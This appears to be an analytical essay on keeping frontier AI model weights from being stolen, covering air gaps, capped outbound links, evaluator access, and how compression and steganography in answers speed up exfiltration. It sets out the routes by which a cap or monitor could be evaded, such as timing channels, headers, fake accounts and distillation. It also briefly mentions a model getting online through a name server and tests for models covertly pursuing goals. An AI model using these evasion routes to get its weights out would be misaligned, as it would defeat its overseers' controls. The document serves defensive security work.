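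A developer who spent about six years on an air-gapped network in the Israeli military is more optimistic. The developer agrees that the work was annoying but considers it doable, and thinks an AI company could make it more comfortable. The developer also argues for starting early, because a company with time could allow home working at first, try out secure offices near employees' homes, and negotiate with the makers of software tools. If it waited for an emergency, its overloaded security staff would probably ban home working.

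This experience is good evidence that programmers can work in isolation, but army programmers don't usually have to release a product before a rival does. Whether isolation is worthwhile for an AI company depends on how much it slows research and how much it reduces the risk of theft. If a company is six months ahead and isolation slows its research by 10 percent, it would lose 1.2 months of its lead each year, while a theft of the weights could erase up to six. To protect the lead on balance, isolation would have to cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points, or by 60 points if it slowed research by 30 percent. A company that also counted the harm a thief could do to the public would accept a smaller reduction.

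Nobody seems to have published a measurement of this slowdown. The closest figures come from changes OpenAI and Anthropic made in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from new security requirements. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and still had its largest planned run on hold in mid-August. The two-week pause and the 11-day pause that followed the September incident total 25 days, or about 7 percent of a year, although each stopped only part of the company's research.

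OpenAI also estimated that monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. A company would have to monitor its models with or without an internet connection.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in its spring programme, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work. After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

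These figures mostly cover the cost of changing systems in a hurry, and they mix isolation with other security work. OpenAI's return to frontier training in October is more encouraging because it shows that a leading company can train models on a stored copy of the web. But its staff still have internet access, so this is a poor guide to how fast people can work without it. A company could measure this by moving one research team onto an isolated network for a few months and comparing its progress with that of a similar team outside.

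## Serving users while the weights stay inside

A network that serves the public needs a live outbound connection, because customers need answers faster than a courier could carry them. It is therefore not air-gapped in Shirey's sense. The weights can't be kept on other machines, because the computation that produces an answer needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights, as Anthropic explains in a paper on confidential inference.

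A company can choose among four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The weights and the model's answers | All sales of that model |
| Users inside an isolated network | The users' secrets, and the weights if every site is secure | The general public, and quick updates |
| A capped link that carries only answers | The weights, if they are much larger than the answers | The air gap, and most images, audio and video |
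| Strongest model isolated, weaker one public | The strongest model's weights and answers | Customers who want the best model |

### Internal use only

The SL5 Standard covers only this case. Staff and AI agents inside the network can query the protected model, and the answers leave its weight enclave over a capped link. To save capacity, Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning, combining results before they leave, and moving programs that need a lot of the model's output into the enclave.

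Internal use also protects a model's answers from rivals, who can get some of them from any public service. A rival can train its own model on those answers, a method called distillation, so the draft lists outputs among the assets to protect.

A company that cuts off users to isolate its weights loses revenue. It might accept the loss once it is close to automating its research, but until then customers' fees help pay for its chips.

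### Users inside an isolated network

In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, for US intelligence agencies. Manson (2024) reported in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* that the work took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. A Microsoft executive called it the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet. About 10,000 people could in theory use it, although the agencies still had to test and accredit it. The weights were on Microsoft's cloud. Because the model was static, it could read users' files without learning from them, which kept secrets out of the weights. A static model needs no connection for routine learning, but it goes out of date unless somebody brings in new versions.

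Google will install Gemini in the customer's own building. The model became generally available on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in August 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption*, 2025). The US government had already approved that version for Secret and Top Secret projects (Techzine, *Google brings Gemini to on-premises data centers with Distributed Cloud*). Google supplies the hardware. Its staff probably also look after the machines at some locations, because a Google white paper mentions "Google operated models" of running the sites.

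Customers carry updates into the air-gapped network by hand. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* tells them to download the software on a connected machine and transfer it on a portable device, "for example, an external hard drive or a thumb drive". For a smaller appliance, Google Cloud's *Update and patch device* has staff transfer the files to an upgrade laptop. Agent.btz and USBStealer crossed air gaps on portable drives like these. Customers also compare a checksum (a hash of the files), but this catches tampering only if the checksum reaches them separately from the drive.

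*New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026) explains that Google's "connected" version runs on the customer's own hardware. The model sits in confidential virtual machines, which the hardware is supposed to make inaccessible to the server's owner. According to Google Cloud, these machines need a constant internet connection so that Google can check that nobody has altered them, and they shut down if the connection fails for more than 30 minutes. This lets Google cut off a stolen server, but it also means the site has no air gap.

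The hosting company Cirrascale blurred this distinction in April 2026, when it announced a single server that could run Gemini "fully disconnected". Its chief executive said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the weights exist only in memory and vanish when the power goes off, and that the server disables itself if anyone tampers with it. New versions come over a private connection or on a replacement server. This seems to conflict with Google's documentation, which says a very similar server, also made by Dell with eight Nvidia chips, needs a constant connection. A disconnected server that loses its model in a power cut also has to reload it from somewhere, and if that is a stored copy, a thief could take it. A buyer should settle both points before calling the server air-gapped.

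The weights' size does little to protect them here. The eight chips in Google's specification have about 1.1 TB of memory in total, so the model is probably smaller than Kimi K3, and a thief could remove the whole server. The weights' security would then depend on the confidential-computing hardware, which may not withstand an attack by a capable state.

The US military has become the largest test of commercial models on classified networks. Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that the Pentagon chose Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI for national security work. By the end of August, o3 was running on Venado. OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work in February 2026. It says in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) that the models run only in the cloud, that it operates its own safety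 software and updates the classifiers (programs that check for forbidden uses), and that cleared OpenAI staff take part. The weights are presumably in a cloud provider's classified data centre. The updates have to enter that network, so it has regular inbound traffic even if it has no connection to the internet.

On 1 May, DefenseScoop (2026) reported similar agreements with eight companies, which the War Department named as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. They will work at Impact Level 6, which Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes as covering information up to secret, and at Level 7, which is for more restricted data. Neither level proves that a system is air-gapped, as SIPRNet shows.

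Anthropic was not among the eight because of a dispute over which military uses its contract could forbid. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) cites a Pentagon official who said that about 90 percent of the classified work on Anthropic's models had moved to other vendors by September. The official called the earlier reliance on a single model a mistake. Using several vendors makes sense for the military, but it puts more companies' weights on its networks. When a contract ends, somebody has to erase every copy of the developer's weights, and the developer can hardly check this from outside a classified network.

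Each new site adds a copy of the weights to guard, and Nevo lists "additional (less secure) copies of sensitive data" among the routes an attacker can use. If each site independently had a 2 percent chance of losing its copy in a given year, a company with ten sites would have an 18 percent chance of losing at least one. The number of sites is growing. NVIDIA announced in 2026 that Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers installed on companies' own premises, and that SpaceXAI's models would follow.

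Like Venado, these deployments mainly protect the customer's data, since the same models usually run on connected machines as well.

### A capped link that carries only answers

To serve the public from a protected site, a company could divide the work between two data centres. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* describes an inner centre that holds the weights and an outer centre that deals with customers. A request would pass through them like this:

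1. A customer sends a question over the internet. The outer centre gives it an ID number and passes both to the inner centre.
2. The strong model in the inner centre writes an answer. Its reasoning and any rejected drafts stay there.
3. The inner centre compresses the answer (a later section explains how) and sends it out with the ID over a link that can carry only a limited amount of data.
4. The outer centre expands the answer, matches the ID to the customer and sends it on.

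Customers expect to see words appear as the model writes them, but sending each word separately would waste much of the link's bandwidth on addresses and other overhead. Redwood Research suggests using a custom protocol to bundle the next ten tokens of 128 answers into one message under a single short ID.

Long questions don't count towards the cap because they travel inwards. A customer can submit a 300-page contract and get back a paragraph. Agents use more of the cap because every command a model sends to search the web or run a program in the outer centre is outbound data. A company could keep heavily used tools, such as the machines that run the model's code, beside the inner centre and let only the result out.

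Operators who use this design accept that intruders may get in. The design carries questions from anyone in the world to software next to the weights and sends replies back. The NCSC warns against this kind of two-way path in its advice on diodes. An attacker who took over the inner centre could send it commands hidden in ordinary questions. The cap still limits how fast the weights can leave, but the attacker could use the model where it is and hide the results among other answers.

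Redwood Research also proposes regularly shuffling the order of the model's neurons, the small units that make up each layer. If the software moves the matching weights too, the model behaves exactly as before. A thief who takes the file in pieces over several months would have pieces from different arrangements and have to work out how they fit together.

The post gives about a 25 percent chance that upload limits could cheaply stop any theft that doesn't get past the building's physical security, and about a 60 percent chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. Its author disclaims security expertise, so these are informed guesses. Anthropic already counts a looser version, limits on outbound bandwidth, among its controls.

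Images, audio and video put far more data on the link. The SL5 draft warns that a cap works only if the protected model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and calls for different controls otherwise. The sizes below are typical of compressed files.

| Output | Size | Number that add up to Kimi K3's 1.56 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Answer of 1,000 words | 6 KB | 260 million |
| One minute of speech | 240 KB | 6.5 million |
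| One picture | 1 MB | 1.6 million |
| One minute of video | 38 MB | About 41,000 |

A service that sent video to 1,000 customers at once would take about 41 minutes to output as much data as the whole model contains. A cap on outgoing data high enough to allow that would hardly slow a thief. Pictures and sound also have more room than plain text for hiding stolen data, because they contain fine detail that nobody notices.

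For speech, the inner centre can send text for an ordinary speech program in the outer centre to read aloud. This cuts the data by a factor of about 250, although the voice loses any tone the strong model would have given it. Charts and diagrams can cross as short drawing instructions. Neither method helps if the protected model generates video, because customers are paying for the detail in its output. Models that only read images and video are much easier to serve, since those files travel inwards.

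### Isolating the strongest model

The SL5 draft lets lower-risk models run outside the weight enclaves, though still inside its isolated network. A company could go further and serve a weaker model to the public from a separate network connected to the internet. An attacker who broke into the public service would find no link to the stronger model, and rivals could not train on the stronger model's answers.

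The company would lose customers to any competitor that sold its own best model. It could limit the loss by releasing each isolated model once comparable models were on the market, when a theft would do less harm.

If the company trains the weaker, public model inside the air-gapped network, moving it out safely is hard. Its weights are a huge file of numbers that no reviewer can read, and a thief could replace some of them with pieces of the stronger model. Training the weaker model outside would be safer. The company could still train it on the stronger model's answers by sending them out as text, but only as fast as people could review them.

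This still seems the best way to keep some income from a model dangerous enough to need SL5, because it doesn't depend on an untested link. The capped link is more attractive for text models whose theft would be expensive but not catastrophic.

### Admitting outside evaluators

Outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities and check developers' safety claims, often before a model's release. METR, for example, measures how well models carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research tests whether models covertly pursue goals of their own. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box evaluators can only send questions and read the answers. Grey-box evaluators also see some of the numbers inside the model, and white-box evaluators get the weights, the architecture, the training data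 and the development documents.

The paper, which drew on 39 experts and had Google's support, finds that developers restrict access because they fear leaks, which leaves evaluators without the information they need. Its seven categories of risk include theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the work ends. An isolated site reduces the last two risks. A password stolen from an evaluator is useless to someone who can't enter the building, and the evaluator loses access when the guards take back the badge.

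Black-box evaluators could use the same link as customers, but thousands of long test transcripts would take up much of its capacity. Redwood Research's design includes an intermediate data centre next to the inner one, where approved researchers can work with the model's output. The intermediate centre has its own limit on what can leave. Evaluators could keep their transcripts there and take out only a report.

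Deeper access has to happen on site because recordings of the model's internal activations are so large. Suppose a model has 100 layers and each passes 10,000 numbers to the next, at two bytes per number. Recording them all produces 2 MB per token, or about 2.7 GB for a 1,000-word answer. RAND's limit of 50 GB a month would allow recordings of only 18 such answers to leave.

The SL5 draft makes such visits difficult. Most evaluators would need an escort in the Red Zone, and Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens to an equivalent standard. Because the enclaves run only signed code, evaluators would also have to hand over their tests beforehand, and a company could then train the model to pass them.

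A better option is an isolated room of the kind RAND describes, where evaluators could run their own code on a temporary copy of the weights. Security staff would check the evaluators' files for malware and keep the tests hidden from the people who train the model. The evaluators should record a hash of the weights so that the company can later show it released the model they tested. When the evaluators finish, two people can erase the copy and destroy the drives.

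The report still has to pass a review before it leaves, and a company might use the review to remove embarrassing findings. The two sides should agree beforehand which technical details the reviewers may delete, and let a third party with access to the full text settle disagreements.

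## Setting a cap on outbound data

A link that can carry only 100 GB a day can't leak more than 100 GB a day, whoever controls the machines behind it. Unlike most defenses, a cap on outbound data also limits the damage from attacks that nobody has foreseen, as long as the attacker can't raise the cap or find another way out.

Greenblatt publicly developed the idea of capping outbound data for Redwood Research in 2024, the same year RAND recommended a yearly limit for SL4. The mechanism can be simple enough to check by hand. Rinberg estimates in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* that it should need fewer than 200 lines of code, or just a wire of limited capacity. For example, an old 10-megabit network card can't send more than 108 GB a day.

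### How long a cap delays a thief

The delay depends on four numbers:

days to steal the weights = weight size ÷ (compression factor × share of the link × daily cap)

The compression factor is the original size divided by the compressed size, and the share is the fraction of the link's capacity that the thief can use. If the weights take up 2 TB and the cap is 100 GB a day, a thief using the whole link would need 20 days to send them uncompressed. Compressing them 14-fold, a factor the next section examines, would cut that to 1.4 days.

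| Daily cap | Whole link, no compression | Whole link, 14-fold compression | A tenth of the link, 14-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 2 days | 3.4 hours | 1.4 days |
| 100 GB | 20 days | 1.4 days | 14 days |
| 10 GB | 200 days | 14 days | 143 days |
| 1 GB | 5.5 years | 143 days | 3.9 years |
| 196 MB | 28 years | 2 years | 20 years |

The last row comes from solving the formula backwards. To hold out for two years against a thief with the whole link and 14-fold compression, the company needs a very low cap:

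2 TB ÷ 14 ÷ 730 days = 196 MB a day, or about 18 kilobits per second

Dial-up modems were faster than that in the 1990s.

The weight size and the compression factor have to be based on the same format. Shrinking a 16-bit model 14-fold leaves just over 1 bit per parameter. Kimi K3's published file already uses about 4.5 bits per parameter, so a thief who compressed it to the same level would shrink it only about fourfold.

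Compression also weakens RAND's limits. Compressing the weights 14-fold would cut the time needed to exfiltrate them under the SL4 limit from 20 years to about 17 months. Under the SL5 monthly ceiling, the time needed to exfiltrate the 2 TB model would fall from 40 months to less than three.

### What real services send

A company can't set the cap below what its users need. Rinberg roughly estimates that OpenAI produces 1 TB of text a day and that a frontier model is also about 1 TB, so a cap alone would delay a thief by about a day.

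The estimate starts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models and handled about a trillion tokens a day in November 2025. Rinberg assumes that half of these were output and that OpenAI produces four times as much. Rinberg mistakenly gives the size of a trillion tokens as 500 GB. At 2 bytes per token it is 2 TB, so the assumptions lead to about 4 TB a day. But Rinberg also thinks the output share is probably below half, and a commenter on the post puts it at about 10 percent, which would lower the total to 0.8 TB.

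The commenter also cites OpenAI's API, which handled 8.64 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. If 10 percent of those tokens were output, at 2 bytes each, that is about 1.7 TB of text a day. Google handled about a quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, which gives 7 TB a day on the same assumptions, or 700 GB per data centre if there were ten. Allowing for growth until about March 2026, the commenter settled on 1 to 10 TB of output per data centre per day, and 1 to 10 TB for the weights. Rinberg largely agreed.

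These are outsiders' guesses, and usage has probably grown since. They also assume a compact format, whereas a token sent as ordinary text takes four or five bytes. But they all suggest that the text a busy public service sends out each day is close to the size of a whole model. One terabyte a day is about 5,000 times the 196 MB that the two-year target allows. If the company compressed its answers tenfold, it could lower the cap to 100 GB a day, but the thief in the example would still need only 1.4 days.

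In a 2024 Redwood Research post, Greenblatt gave a reason to expect a better ratio of output to weights. He argued that a developer who planned to generate vast amounts of text with its best model would do better to spend more on training, so the model's lifetime output should exceed the size of its weights by a few orders of magnitude at most, and perhaps by much less. One example was a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book for everyone on Earth, or about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to an optimistic 0.1 bits per token, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

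Outbound traffic has reached the expected volume, but models have apparently not reached 100 TB. By the commenter's figures, Google's models were writing a combined 800 trillion tokens every eight months in mid-2025, while Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte". Even at 0.1 bits per token, that output would come to 10 TB, five times the size of a 2 TB model.

Greenblatt gave a 25 percent chance that upload limits would cheaply provide a near-guarantee against remote theft. That estimate therefore looks too high today for a popular text service. The 60 percent estimate that they would at least be a useful layer of defense has held up better.

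Internal use fits under a tight cap more easily, but still takes effort. Rinberg estimates that models and agents produce about 5 GB of output a week for a team of about 20 AI safety researchers, or about 36 MB per person per day. A thousand such researchers would need 36 GB a day, and a cap that high would let someone move the compressed 2 TB model out in four days. If the company compressed the text tenfold, a cap of 196 MB a day would be enough for about 55 researchers. A large laboratory that wants the two-year delay would have to keep most of its agents' work inside the weight enclave.

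### Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft

Anthropic introduced what it called "preliminary" egress bandwidth controls when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that many of the company's other new controls followed established practice, but these were more experimental. Security systems can also block traffic that looks unusual.

Anthropic expected its limits on outbound data to become so low over time that a thief could hardly finish stealing the model weights before being detected, even after compromising much of its systems. It did not say that the limits were already low enough. Setting them had already forced staff to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect intruders. Anthropic described the controls as preparation for air-gapped networks, in case it eventually needed them.

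The controls were still in use in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's own report. Anthropic listed them among ten protections for its weights and redacted caveats on six without identifying which, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have known gaps. These accounts don't give a rate, so nobody outside the company can use the formula to calculate how long a theft would take.

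In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built a prototype of its main workflows under "extreme security practices" and looked at which systems would take longest to change for air-gapped operation.

The SL5 Standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for a hardware limit on outbound data from each weight enclave, low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long even if nobody noticed. Companies must also track their bandwidth use and look for unusual traffic, but the hardware limit has to hold if those measures fail.

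The draft tells each company to calculate its own cap from the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and lists the cap among the open questions. A fixed number of gigabytes would soon be out of date. A common target, such as two years to exfiltrate the weights at a stated compression factor, would last longer and let outsiders compare companies.

### Fast, intermediate and slow theft

Rinberg distinguishes three speeds of theft. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. For example, an attacker who controls 10,000 servers might take one ten-thousandth of the weights from each. An intermediate theft lasts days or weeks, long enough for people to notice and stop it. A slow theft takes so long, perhaps two years, that newer models overtake the stolen one before the thief has all of it.

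An egress cap slows a fast theft to an intermediate speed. Defenders then have to use monitoring to catch the thief, or at least to force the thief to send so little data at a time that the theft becomes slow.

A company can therefore base its cap on how quickly it expects to respond. If it is confident it can find and stop a theft within three days, the formula gives a cap of about 48 GB a day for the 2 TB model. Past insider thefts are a reason for caution about such confidence, since the CIA took a year to notice that it had lost its hacking tools.

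The two-year target also has a weakness, because it assumes that a stolen model loses its value as better ones appear. That is true for a commercial rival. But a model that could help someone build a weapon would be just as dangerous two years later, so its developer should aim for a longer delay.

### Room for busy hours

The commenter asked Rinberg whether someone would notice if all of OpenAI's requests failed for 24 hours. A thief who used the whole link would block customers' requests, and their complaints would reveal the theft. Rinberg agreed and noted that a thief limited to 10 percent of the traffic would need ten times as long.

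A thief is least likely to be noticed when using capacity that customers leave spare, and a cap that allows for peaks can leave a lot of it. Suppose a service sends 1 TB on a normal day but runs at three times its average rate in the busiest hour. A cable just fast enough for that hour can carry 3 TB a day. A thief could use the other 2 TB to take the whole example model, uncompressed, in one day without delaying any answers.

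Rinberg suggests token bucket rate limiting, which has nothing to do with a model's tokens. The limiter builds up an allowance at a steady rate, up to a maximum, and every byte sent uses some of it. When the allowance runs out, data has to wait. If the allowance grows by 1.2 TB a day and the limiter can store 75 GB of it, the service can handle its busy hour, but the thief can send only about 200 GB a day, so the same theft takes about 10 days instead of one.

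This needs a counter, which is more complicated than a slow cable and has more ways to fail. A company could use both a counter for the daily total and a cable that can carry little more than the peak. It could also delay work that isn't urgent until quiet hours, which would lower the peak and allow a slower cable.

### Where the limit should sit

A limit set in software on the servers that hold the weights offers little protection, because an attacker who takes over a server can change it. Separate limits for each server are also weak, since thousands of servers can each send a small part of the weights. The cap has to apply to the total data leaving all the servers and be enforced on equipment that an attacker can't reach from them.

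Redwood Research proposes a building with a single entrance for people, electricity and data cables, so that nobody can easily add a cable that the company doesn't count. The outgoing cables would be physically too slow to carry the weights out quickly. Splitters would copy the light in the optical fibre to several independent meters, some of them made by different processes in case one type had a hidden flaw. The meters would have no internet connection, only a display for staff to read.

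The computers that operate the cable also need protection. An attacker who compromised them could encode stolen data in the timing of messages, which a byte counter would not detect.

The meters should count each message's network headers as well as its contents, because a thief can hide data in the headers too. Headers then use up much of the cap when messages are very small. Standard internet headers add at least 40 bytes to every packet, while Redwood Research's bundle of ten tokens from each of 128 answers would need only 16 bytes at 0.1 bits per token. A company that wants a cap as tight as 196 MB a day would need its own simpler protocol.

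Where the cap sits inside the data centre also affects how low it can be. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) proposes separating the servers that run the language model from those that combine text with other media and send the result to users. A cap between the two groups has to allow only for the language model's output, so images generated by a less sensitive model don't raise the limit.

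Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, 2026) suggest several layers, with stricter limits on outbound data for more capable models. The strongest model would send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer. Rinberg points out that this is less useful if every model above a certain level is equally dangerous, because the outer models would then need the strictest limit too.

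A company that keeps copies of a model at several sites should add up the sites' caps. If ten data centres may each send 100 GB a day, a thief with access to all of them can take a different tenth of the weights from each and steal 1 TB a day.

This is a practical problem for Anthropic, which offers Claude directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. In 2025 Anthropic published a list of controls that outside partners have to match. The list doesn't mention egress limits, although it may not be complete. The company has since warned that its weights become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers with uneven security.

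### How a cap fails

Exceptions are probably the most common problem. An engineer gets one for a good reason, to move a large file, and nobody cancels it afterwards. In 2025, Anthropic said it still had to work on "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls. An exception large enough for one 2 TB transfer is large enough for the whole model, so each one should expire automatically and cover only a named file. Better still, the company can send large files on encrypted drives and allow no exceptions on the link.

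Management traffic, which engineers use to control servers remotely and collect logs and measurements from them, can also use up a tight cap. Redwood Research expects this traffic to be tiny, but it will be only if the company limits it. If 1,000 servers each send one kilobyte of measurements per second, they produce 86 GB a day, more than 400 times the 196 MB cap. The company would have to store and analyse nearly all of this data inside the boundary.

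A cap on customer traffic would not limit data that left by another route, such as a separate network for managing the servers, a supplier's remote connection to the cooling system, or a name server like the one that let OpenAI's model get online in September. Before setting the cap, staff should trace every cable and radio in the building and disconnect what they can.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends supporting the cap with a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which no message may leave the model's servers unless it matches an incoming request. Malware then can't send data without a matching request, and a thief who submits requests has to use accounts that the company can check. Even if every byte of a 6 KB answer were stolen data, the 2 TB model, once compressed, would take about 24 million answers to steal. The rule needs a size limit on each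 answer, or a thief could take far more with each request.

An attacker who controlled the data centre could also get around the cap by training a smaller model there to imitate the original, then sending that out instead. Redwood Research thinks this would be hard to hide, because it would occupy many chips for a long time. The risk is therefore lower for a company that can account for what its chips are doing.

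Even the tightest cap lets small secrets out, and *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) makes the same point about very slow leaks hidden in a model's answers. At 18 kilobits per second, a 100 MB fine-tuning add-on leaves in half a day. A cap gives even less protection to an organisation that runs a public model with its own private add-on. At the 0.7 GB a day that Rinberg estimates for a small team, an add-on of 10 to 200 MB could leave in 20 minutes to seven hours.

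## Compressing the weights and compressing the answers

A thief who compresses the weights needs fewer days to get them out under a given cap on outgoing data, but the company can lower the cap if it compresses the model's answers. On current evidence, the two effects roughly cancel out.

### How small a thief can make the weights

A company has to run a model in its compressed form, so it usually stops at about 4 bits per parameter. A thief can go further and repair the damage after the theft. Brown, Rivera and colleagues tested this in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. Their method has four steps:

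1. Divide each layer's weights into small groups and sort similar groups into clusters.
2. Replace each group with the number of its cluster and a scaling factor. A codebook lists the typical values for each cluster.
3. Subtract the result from the original weights and compress what is left in the same way, up to four times.
4. After the theft, rebuild the weights from the codebook and train the model to recover its abilities.

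For Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model, the repair used 1 billion tokens, or about 0.01 percent of the original training data. If the same share were enough for a model that cost $200 million to train, the repair would cost less than $30,000.

The table gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns about 25. (The paper labels its rows by the number of bits, so its "low compression" row is the most compressed.)

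| Model | Bits per parameter | Compression factor | MMLU score | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 | 70.5 |

Brown and colleagues claim 16- to 100-fold compression "with minimal trade-offs", which is more than these results support. The smaller model held up well at 14-fold, but the larger one lost 22 points at 11-fold. The larger model's repair used only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many as the smaller model's, so more training might have helped.

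The upper end of the claim seems to rest on Llama-3-70B, a much larger model. Brown and colleagues suggest that it might shrink 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, because its compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but they lacked the computing power for a full evaluation. Numerical closeness is weak evidence because larger models tend to have smaller weights, and if all the weights are near zero, replacing every one with zero also gives a small error.

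Information theory gives another reason to doubt 160-fold compression. If the weights behave like independent random draws from a bell curve, storing them at R bits each leaves an average squared error of at least 2^(−2R) times their variance. That is 6 percent of the variance at 2 bits, 20 percent at 1.15 bits and 87 percent at 0.1 bits. Kim (2026) notes in *NariQ* that a random rotation makes weights look much like such draws, and that the best codes are within about 10 percent of the limit at 2 bits. To reach 160-fold, a thief would have to find a lot of hidden structure in the weights or relearn most of the model during the repair.

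### Results on larger models in 2026

Kim tested Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model, and compressed copies of it on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks that each take an agent about 150 actions. The original solved 44 of the 113 tasks, a copy at 2.5 bits solved 46, and a copy at 2 bits solved 33. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) shrank a 14-billion-parameter model nearly eightfold, from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, and the model's score on a mathematics test fell only from 97.5 to 94.8.

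Both papers show that easier tests can miss the damage done by compression. Kim cites a 3-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B, made by another group, that scored within a point of the original on competition mathematics but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks. Sukthanker and Cameron found that leaving out parts of their method hardly changed a small model's average on seven question-answering tests but lowered its mathematics score from 43 to between 28 and 37.

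The MMLU result at 1.15 bits therefore probably understates the damage. Brown and colleagues also measured how well the model predicted ordinary web text, and the probability it gave to the correct next token typically fell by about a third.

Below 1 bit per weight, the claimed compression factors are larger but the evidence is thinner. *NanoQuant* (Chong and Kim, 2026) reports compressing the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 by 25.8 times in 13 hours on one chip, although the conference version gives 24 times. *BTC-LLM* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3.1 percent drop in accuracy for a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model at 0.8 bits. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and neither result shows whether a current model could still complete long tasks after such compression.

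The advertised number of bits per weight can also understate a model's compressed size. In *LittleBit*, Lee, Kim and colleagues went as low as 0.1 bits per weight, which should give a 160-fold reduction, but the 13-billion-parameter model shrank only about 31-fold, presumably because some parts stayed at higher precision. *All for 1-Bit* (2026) finds that methods described as 1-bit often need 2 to 4 bits per weight, including scaling factors and other side data.

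Frontier models may compress better than these smaller ones. *An empirical study of LLaMA3 quantization* (2024) found that a 70-billion-parameter model degraded less at low precision than an 8-billion-parameter one. *QMoE* (2023) reports nearly 20-fold compression of an early trillion-parameter model that, like Kimi K3, had most of its weights in experts. It is also becoming common to compress a model and then train it further to recover accuracy. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes one such model, with its experts compressed to about 2 bits.

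A defender can treat 8-fold compression of 16-bit weights as well established. A factor of 14 is a sensible basis for a cap, and 32 is a reasonable worst case. It would be a mistake to wait for proof that a stolen copy would perform as well as the original, since even the 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B solved three quarters as many tasks as the full model.

### A model of the theft

Brown and colleagues also estimated how long a theft through a public service would take. They assume that the thief controls the server but not the building, and that the company checks whether outgoing traffic looks like normal answers. The thief therefore opens fake customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights in the answers to them, which is a form of steganography. The time needed is:

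days = model size ÷ (compression factor × data per account per day × number of accounts × hidden share)

The example assumes a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. Each account receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 KB, and a tenth of that text carries stolen data. The thief uses 200,000 accounts, which is 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and so receives 600 MB of stolen data a day. At that rate, stealing the weights would take 6,000 days uncompressed, or about 188 days if they were compressed 32-fold.

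If the company has a 0.1 percent chance of detecting the theft each day, the thief's chance of finishing is 0.999 raised to the number of days the theft takes. Compression raises that chance from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. With the better-supported compression factor of 14, the theft takes 429 days and has a 65 percent chance of success.

The result depends most on the detection rate. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 percent a day cuts the chance of completing the 188-day theft from 83 to 15 percent. Brown and colleagues also assume that the rate stays the same however much the thief sends, which they acknowledge as a limitation. A rate of 0.1 percent a day looks low for an operation that runs 200,000 fake accounts for six months. With 2,000 accounts, the same theft would take 51 years.

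The type of output can matter more than compression:

| Each account's daily output | Uncompressed weights | 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and one picture | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, a picture and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One picture a day speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than 32-fold compression does, which strengthens the case for generating media on separate machines.

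### Compressing text with a weak model

A company that splits its service between an inner and an outer data centre can compress each answer before it crosses the link. Arithmetic coding does this with identical copies of a weak language model at both ends:

1. The strong model in the inner centre writes an answer.
2. The weak model beside it reads the answer from the start and estimates the probability of every possible next token at each point.
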